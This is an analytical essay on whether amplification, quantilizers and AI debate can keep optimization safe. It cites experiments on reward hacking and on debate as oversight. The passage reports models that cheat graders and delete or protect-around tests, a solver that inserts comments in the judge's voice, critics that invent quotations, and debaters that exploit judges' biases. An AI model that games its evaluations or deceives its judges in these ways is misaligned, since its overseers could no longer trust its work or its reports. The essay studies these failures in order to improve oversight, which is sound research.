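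Measurements of outright cheating show the same pattern. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that on one benchmark DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a related model trained with more reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one small model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, reaching a rate of about 60%. A larger model learned to cheat only after earlier training on examples, and it then reached about 96%. IBM Research adds that such exploits can carry over to new tasks and spread to other models through distillation, the step that connects one round of Demski's scheme to the next.

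A behavior can start out extremely rare and still become dominant through training. Suppose training covers 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own honest method, and working out what the grader checks helps with all of them. Training then reinforces that habit about 1,000 times as often as any single honest method, so it can start roughly 1,000 times rarer and still keep up. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in a mathematical toy model, where reward-seeking can start from a very low probability and still take over if training is diverse enough.

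But selection can also spread good behavior. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits in realistic situations improved results on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that came to cheat often during training without becoming broadly malicious. Which behavior spreads depends on what the score rewards, so better scoring helps. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), restricting access to files and protecting the tests cut cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, with little change in the rate of successful work.

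### From language models to human base distributions

All of these experiments started with language models rather than samples of a trusted person's behavior. Language models are trained on text about cheating, graders and AI systems that exploit them, so they may well cheat more often than a careful human would. The starting rates therefore don't transfer to a human base distribution. The increases don't transfer directly either, because they depend on the score and the training method.

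The arithmetic of selection does transfer, because it doesn't depend on who produced the drafts. Suppose one programmer in 1,000 can fix a difficult fault overnight, and one in 10,000 would delete the test that reveals it. If the score only counts passing tests, both get through. Every selected output then passes, but about one in 11 does so because the test was deleted, compared with one in 10,000 before selection.

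Repeated selection can improve on that ratio if the scores improve. The hardening in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* let through about an eighth of the cheating and nearly all the good work. Three independent checks of that quality would reduce the deleted tests from one for every ten real repairs to about one for every 5,000. But if the same disguised cheat got past all three, the second and third checks would achieve nothing. Systems that descend from the same model and learned from one another what a good score looks like are especially likely to miss the same cheats.

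The experiments also measured cheating that happens in a noticeable percentage of cases. A base distribution for dangerous tasks might need a catastrophe rate as low as one in ten million, and none of these tests would have detected a behavior that rare, before or after training.

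## Whether the optimization has only been moved

Repeated selection does over several rounds what a strict quantilizer does in one. If every form of amplification amounts to repeated selection, a better base distribution does not improve safety, because the dangerous optimization has only moved from the quantilizer to the process that produces its base distribution.

### The relocation argument

The worry can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

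1. If humans solve a task with probability p, solving it reliably takes about log2(1/p) bits of improvement over ordinary human output.
2. Some process has to supply those bits.
3. That process is as dangerous as selecting for the same number of bits directly, with a proxy score.
4. So amplification gains nothing.

The count of bits follows from the earlier result that any strategy which always solves the task must make some solution at least 1/p times as likely as an ordinary human would. With p at one in a million, that is 19.9 bits. It is also reasonable to say that some process must supply these bits, as long as "process" covers more than selection. For example, a laboratory test that identifies the one effective compound among 1,024 supplies ten bits without anyone ranking plans.

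The premise about danger is false as a general rule. Multiplying two 50-digit numbers correctly takes about 332 more bits of optimization than guessing the product, yet a person can do it harmlessly with pencil and paper. A quantilizer that selected among guesses would need a q of about 10^(−100), which would make its guarantee worthless at any catastrophe rate we could hope to establish. So the number of bits doesn't determine how dangerous a process is. The premise could still be true of particular kinds of amplification, depending on how they produce those bits.

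### Blind selection and deliberation

Selecting plans by a proxy score also selects for errors in the score. Suppose a plan's score is its true quality plus an error, with the two independent and equally variable. Then, on average, error accounts for half of a plan's lead over the average score, however hard the operator selects. If huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, nearly all of an extreme score may be error. Deleting the complaints form, for example, gets the top score only because recorded complaints are a poor measure of unhappy customers, so the operator is more likely to choose that plan when selecting harder.

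Now suppose the shop manager spends a week on the problem instead. The manager reads the complaints, notices that most mention a double charge, and traces it to the billing software. Each step makes the right repair more likely without making deletion of the form more likely, because the manager is trying to find out why customers are unhappy, not looking for any way to lower the number. The owner can also read the manager's notes and ask about any step that seems odd.

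This kind of thinking can therefore raise p a lot while leaving c unchanged or lowering it. It is safer than selection partly because the manager cares about things the score doesn't measure, and partly because someone else can follow the reasoning. Both advantages can fail, because Bob's aims may drift over a thousand years and the reasons people give for a decision often aren't their real ones.

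Most real thinking also includes some guessing and checking, and HCH might need a lot of it to imitate sudden insights. This guessing and checking counts as selection even though it happens before the quantilizer starts. In the earlier example, amplification supplied 16.6 of the 19.9 bits and a quantilizer at q = 0.1 supplied the other 3.3. Suppose some of the 16.6 bits come from sampling ideas and keeping whatever looks good to an evaluator who can't tell disguised disasters from solutions. Each of those bits can double the catastrophe rate, which otherwise stays at one in ten million.

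| Blind bits inside amplification | Blind bits in total | Cap on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | 8.3 | 1 in 31,000 |
| 10 | 13.3 | 1 in 980 |
| 16.6 | 19.9 | 1 in 10 |

An operator who looked only at q would expect the top row in every case. The relocation argument is entirely right about the bottom row, where the advantage over quantilizing ordinary humans is gone. It is partly right about the rows between, and nobody has a good way to measure which row a given form of amplification is in.

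### Passing the buck

Christiano's case for iterated amplification amounts to rejecting the premise about danger. He hoped that developers could add capability without introducing a search for the wrong thing. If they can, the bits of optimization come from safe sources.

A commenter who discussed the idea with him thought this left the hard part unsolved, and gave an example based on game-playing programs, in which a thousand helpers choose a chess move together. Each looks at one position, asks other helpers about the positions that could follow, and reports the best result back up. As long as the helpers do their jobs, their kindness or cruelty doesn't affect the move. The quality of the move depends on whether this kind of search suits the problem and whether the formula scores the final positions well. The commenter concluded that amplification was "passing the alignment buck" to the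 strategy for combining many small pieces of work, which seemed just as hard to get right as an ordinary AI. An ordinary search might even be safer, because its designers can make it account for safety as it runs, so that it looks at fewer dangerous options.

The chess example seems right about chess, but its point applies less well to the transit example. There, the copy who weighs roadworks against a faster line uses ordinary human judgment, and a cruel copy would give a different answer. The charge that the optimization has only been moved gets stronger as more of the tree follows a fixed procedure.

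Yudkowsky raised a related problem using AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searched for good moves, trained a network to predict the results of the search, and then used that network to search better. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, which gave every round an outside standard. Suppose there were no such standard, and each new network were trained only to reach the state that the last one would have reached after running for longer. If the original network didn't keep getting better with more time, nothing in the process would reveal it. Amplification has no outside standard for most questions and has to rely on people's own opinions about how well they are doing.

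Christiano replied that people will eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face, even if each person has only a short time. If he is right, human judgment can serve the same function as the rules do in Go. But this is a prediction about conditions nobody has observed, and it is much easier to believe for mathematics than for economic policy.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme can't produce a powerful aligned AI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". On this view the scheme is circular. His conclusion rests largely on the argument, described earlier, that only a superintelligence could imitate people well enough. Yudkowsky also set out what would change his mind. Developers would have to be able to build imperfect imitations of people, and teams of those imitations, before some other AI caused a disaster. The imitations would have to keep the originals'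 good character. The teams would have to be capable enough to make a decisive difference while their members' good intentions still controlled the result. Developers would also need some way to trust the AI doing the imitating, using perhaps 100 vetted people and running perhaps 20 times, rather than a million times, slower than a less careful project.

Christiano was stricter about speed, and thought even a tenfold slowdown would be nearly fatal. He considered the other difficulties legitimate but didn't see why they counted against amplification in particular, since most of them would also affect the alternatives. That is a fair reply to someone choosing a research program, but it doesn't help an operator who wants to know whether c' is one in ten million.

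### When moving a problem is progress

Moving a problem is worthwhile if doing so makes it easier to inspect, test or correct. The Riemann proof is the clearest success because, with Lean, people had to trust little beyond one short statement and a few small programs, which they could examine for years.

For tasks without a proof checker, an operator can examine the output, examine the steps that led to it, or vouch for the whole process. Examining the output takes the least effort and works even if a hostile AI wrote the output, but it only catches harms that are visible in the result. For example, Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube program passes every test of whether it solves cubes, but those tests wouldn't reveal any harm hidden in the program.

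Examining the steps could expose the program's hidden phone signals, but only if the written steps are the ones that produced the output. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes pilot experiments in which language models reached correct answers to mathematics problems through nonsensical intermediate steps. This happened even on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the models were unlikely to have memorized. A reviewer could not have used the reasoning to judge the answer, or the answer to judge the reasoning.

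Designers can't easily fix this by requiring a tidier layout. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When they made the model set out its solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the steps and then fell quickly.

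When nobody can judge the output or follow the steps, as with whatever Bob writes in year 900, people can only vouch for the process. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's decisions, for example, can still ask how the surgeon's earlier patients did. But such a record is only useful if the new cases resemble the old ones, and the purpose of amplification is to handle cases that don't. Splitting the work into steps still helps, even if no single step proves much, because people can stop between steps and change something, which they can't do with a plan that arrives complete after a thousand years.

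### Letting debates decide how hard to select

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a way to keep some selection while making it easier to examine the decision about how much to use. Her proposal, autocalibrated quantilized debate, builds on a 2018 idea by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or a weaker AI decides who won. The hope is that a judge who couldn't assess an answer alone can still tell which side has exposed a flaw in the other's case.

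Kosoy's main fear about ordinary debate is that a superintelligent debater might find words that stop the judge from reasoning properly at all. Kosoy calls such statements "Lovecraftian", after the horror writer. Quantilizing the debaters would make them rare. If the base distribution is what human debaters say, and humans almost never say such things, a debater at quantile q says them at most 1/q times as often. (Kosoy also considers two other bases, one uniform and one that favors statements a simple program could produce.)

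This leaves the problem of choosing q. If it is too large, the debaters are too weak to be useful, and if it is too small, they are dangerous. Kosoy suggests letting the debates settle it:

1. Choose a series of quantiles, starting with one so mild that it is certainly safe and shrinking gradually.
2. Hold a debate at the current quantile about whether moving to the next one is a good idea.
3. If the judge says yes, move to the next quantile and repeat. Stop at the first no.
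4. Use the final quantile to debate the real question, such as how to protect the world from dangerous AI.

Holding every debate might take too long, so Kosoy would train a system to predict the verdicts. Predicting a yes or no should be much easier than predicting everything a person would say.

This approach is attractive because people decide on each increase in the debaters' power while the debaters are still weaker. The extra debates also add little risk. Suppose one human speech in a trillion would break the judge's reasoning, each debate has six speeches, and q falls from 0.1 to 0.000001 in tenfold steps. At the final setting, the chance of such a speech during a debate is at most six in a million. One debate at each of the five milder settings adds about 11% to that bound. The bound covers only harm from a single speech. A trap that the debater builds over all six speeches could be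 far more likely, because the factors of 1/q multiply.

The guarantee also doesn't protect against ordinary mistakes. Suppose the right answers would be five yeses and then a no, and the judge is wrong one time in ten. The series stops too early 41% of the time and goes too far about 6% of the time. Random errors mostly leave the debaters too weak, which is better than if the errors favored more optimization.

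### Are deceptive answers harder to find than good ones?

The proposal depends on Kosoy's explicit assumption that a bad answer that survives a debate is harder to produce than a good one. If so, for some range of q, the debaters are strong enough to find good answers but not strong enough to find deceptive ones.

Kosoy thinks this is fairly solid for plans to deal with AI risk. We don't worry that researchers will stumble on a plan that fools everyone even after an opponent points out all its flaws, and it is hard to imagine someone writing one even on purpose. People also seem unlikely to devise a Lovecraftian statement in the foreseeable future. If making AI safe is harder for us than devising one, Kosoy argues, the situation is hopeless anyway. When the debate is about whether to lower q again, the debater who wants to stop can win by presenting a plan that is better than continuing.

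In the terms used earlier, Kosoy is claiming that c/p is small for human plans once an opponent has attacked them. The opponent acts as part of the evaluator and lowers f, the fraction of disasters that get through. This is plausible for blunders that an opponent can point out, but less plausible for mistakes that everyone in the debate shares. For example, doctors defended bloodletting for centuries despite having many critics.

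The obfuscated arguments problem in debate theory also directly threatens the assumption. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a debater who splits a claim into many smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, so that neither side can feasibly work out which. Suppose the debater says that a very large number has no factors, and supports this with a thousand claims, each that it has no factors in a particular range. If the number is the product of two big primes, the opponent may be sure that the argument is wrong but would have to factor the number to say where. The judge sees a thousand reasonable claims and an opponent who can't show which one is false.

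The same paper proposes a form of debate in which the opponent estimates how likely each smaller claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) explains that this version handles a broad class of problems that divide into parts but introduced a condition called stability, which roughly means that slight errors about the parts must not overturn the conclusion. A proof fails that condition because a single false step ruins it, while a judgment that rests on many independent pieces of evidence might meet it.

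### Change the quantile or change the base?

A commenter objected that Kosoy was wrong to focus on adjusting q, because the serious difficulties are defining the proxy score and the base distribution and keeping both open to correction. The commenter also considered adjusting those "strictly more general" than adjusting q, and so saw no reason to single q out. They preferred to enlarge the base through debate. People would hold debates slightly beyond what they can reliably judge, learn from how those go, and extend the range of debates they can trust.

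Kosoy answered that the score is already well defined, because it is the judge's ruling, and that there are concrete proposals for the base. The quantile is the part nobody knows how to set. Developers can correct the AI by changing it between debates. Kosoy also denied that changing the base is more general, since an extreme q gives a fully predictable maximizer, which no quantilizer with a different base and score could match.

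On that last point the commenter seems to be right. A base that puts all of its probability on one plan produces that plan at any q. More generally, an operator can take the distribution a strict quantilizer would produce, call it the new base, and draw from it without selecting. The cap on the density ratio then looks perfect, although the system has not changed. This is the relocation argument in its simplest form, and it is a good reason to prefer Kosoy's approach where that approach is strong enough. When we lower q, we know the worst-case increase in harm relative to people whose behavior we have seen. Replacing the base removes that reference point, so we need new evidence about the replacement.

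But Kosoy's approach may not be strong enough. Kosoy is skeptical about dividing up thinking as HCH does, so the debaters would have to find solutions by selecting among things people might say. Kosoy also admits that with human debaters as the base, their behavior may be too rich to predict reliably, which is the same problem that amplified imitation has.

### What happens when debaters try harder

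Kosoy's assumption is partly an empirical claim, and several recent experiments provide evidence about it. Most compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer unopposed.

The pilot experiments on mathematics come from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). In that paper, Elasky and colleagues had a strong model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker model judge whether the answers were correct. In debate, but not in consultancy, a critic also gave its opinion of each answer. With three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that weights recognizing right and wrong answers equally. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers.

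One problem was to write a program that builds a tree with n nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposed program rejected a total only if it was below n, but the minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge could check that one claim in a minute instead of assessing the whole program. It confirmed that a total of 3 is impossible for three nodes and rejected the program.

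For the other two pairs, debate made no difference. The critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges often didn't check the critics' claims. In one case the critic correctly said that a program failed when n was zero, but the judge dismissed this by citing a special case that the program didn't contain.

Those models were not under especially strong pressure to win. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, increased that pressure in 2026 with best-of-N sampling. The researchers drew 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the debaters picked the versions the judge favored most. On the programming problems, selecting solutions this way with no critic made them more convincing and less accurate, even though selection went no further than the best of 20, or about 4.3 bits. Adding a critic removed the effect.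 Selecting the most effective critiques as well made no clear difference, and on a set of formal mathematics problems a further round of rebuttals reduced accuracy. The main analysis used only 28 problems, all of which the solver got right less than 60% of the time, but the general trends were similar on 30 problems picked at random from those it solved only some of the time.

For those programming problems and that judge, Kosoy's assumption was false without an opponent, because even mild selection found convincing wrong answers faster than right ones. The assumption held with an opponent, at least up to the selection pressure the researchers applied.

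Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, went much further by training the debaters with reinforcement learning. One model both wrote solutions to mathematics problems and played the critic, and a weaker model that was no longer being trained judged the debates. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

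Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments in the judge's voice, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with a critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because operators who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

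In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time because the judge favored length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations from the solver's work and the judge often believed them, although letting the solver reply offset much of the damage. They also mention similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

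This result favors debate as a check, but it came after people saw the game go wrong and repaired it. In an earlier study that also favored debate, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters trained to win, but found no such effect for consultants.

The experiment closest to Kosoy's proposal is *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*. Its judge was a small program that classified a picture after seeing only four of its 36 squares. A consultant that saw the whole picture chose a class, then chose squares to make the judge as confident as possible in that class. In the debates, an opponent chose half of the squares to undermine that confidence. The researchers used quantilizers to vary how the players chose squares, from picking at random to always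 picking the best ones.

As the consultant selected harder, the class it chose was correct less often on all six versions of the picture sets, with total drops of 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. With an opponent, accuracy at the strongest selection was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting point. The opponent therefore prevented most of the loss, but no level of selection beat random squares by more than about 2.9 points. Random squares were already informative here, which made selection nearly redundant. The researchers note that this wouldn't hold for random lines from a book. When they trained the judge on the debates themselves, it was no longer easy to fool, and debate had no meaningful advantage over consultancy. They suspect that the opponent had mainly been keeping the consultant away from rare, misleading combinations of squares, much as a quantilizer does.

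Whatever the method, oversight probably gets harder as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system widens. According to Elasky and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of oversight game and found that debate did best at a fixed gap, but that success rates fell in all four as the supervised system grew stronger.

### Human judges

Kosoy's judge is a person. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no improvement. When groups voted and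 votes were weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges gained less consistently from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. This matters for Kosoy's plan to predict verdicts instead of holding every debate, because a predictor would have to reproduce how debate changes people's judgments, and debate evidently changes other models' judgments differently.

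People can also be manipulated. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the way a debater presents an argument can shift people's verdicts regardless of which side is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on a harder audience, people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change.

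An accuracy of 57.6% is an improvement for people who began below chance, but it is too low for Kosoy's procedure. A judge that accurate would correctly answer yes five times in a row only about 6% of the time. Larger groups and longer debates would presumably raise accuracy. However, Carro's debaters were following instructions and had not been trained to win, and in Kenton's experiments the solver learned to impersonate the judge through training.
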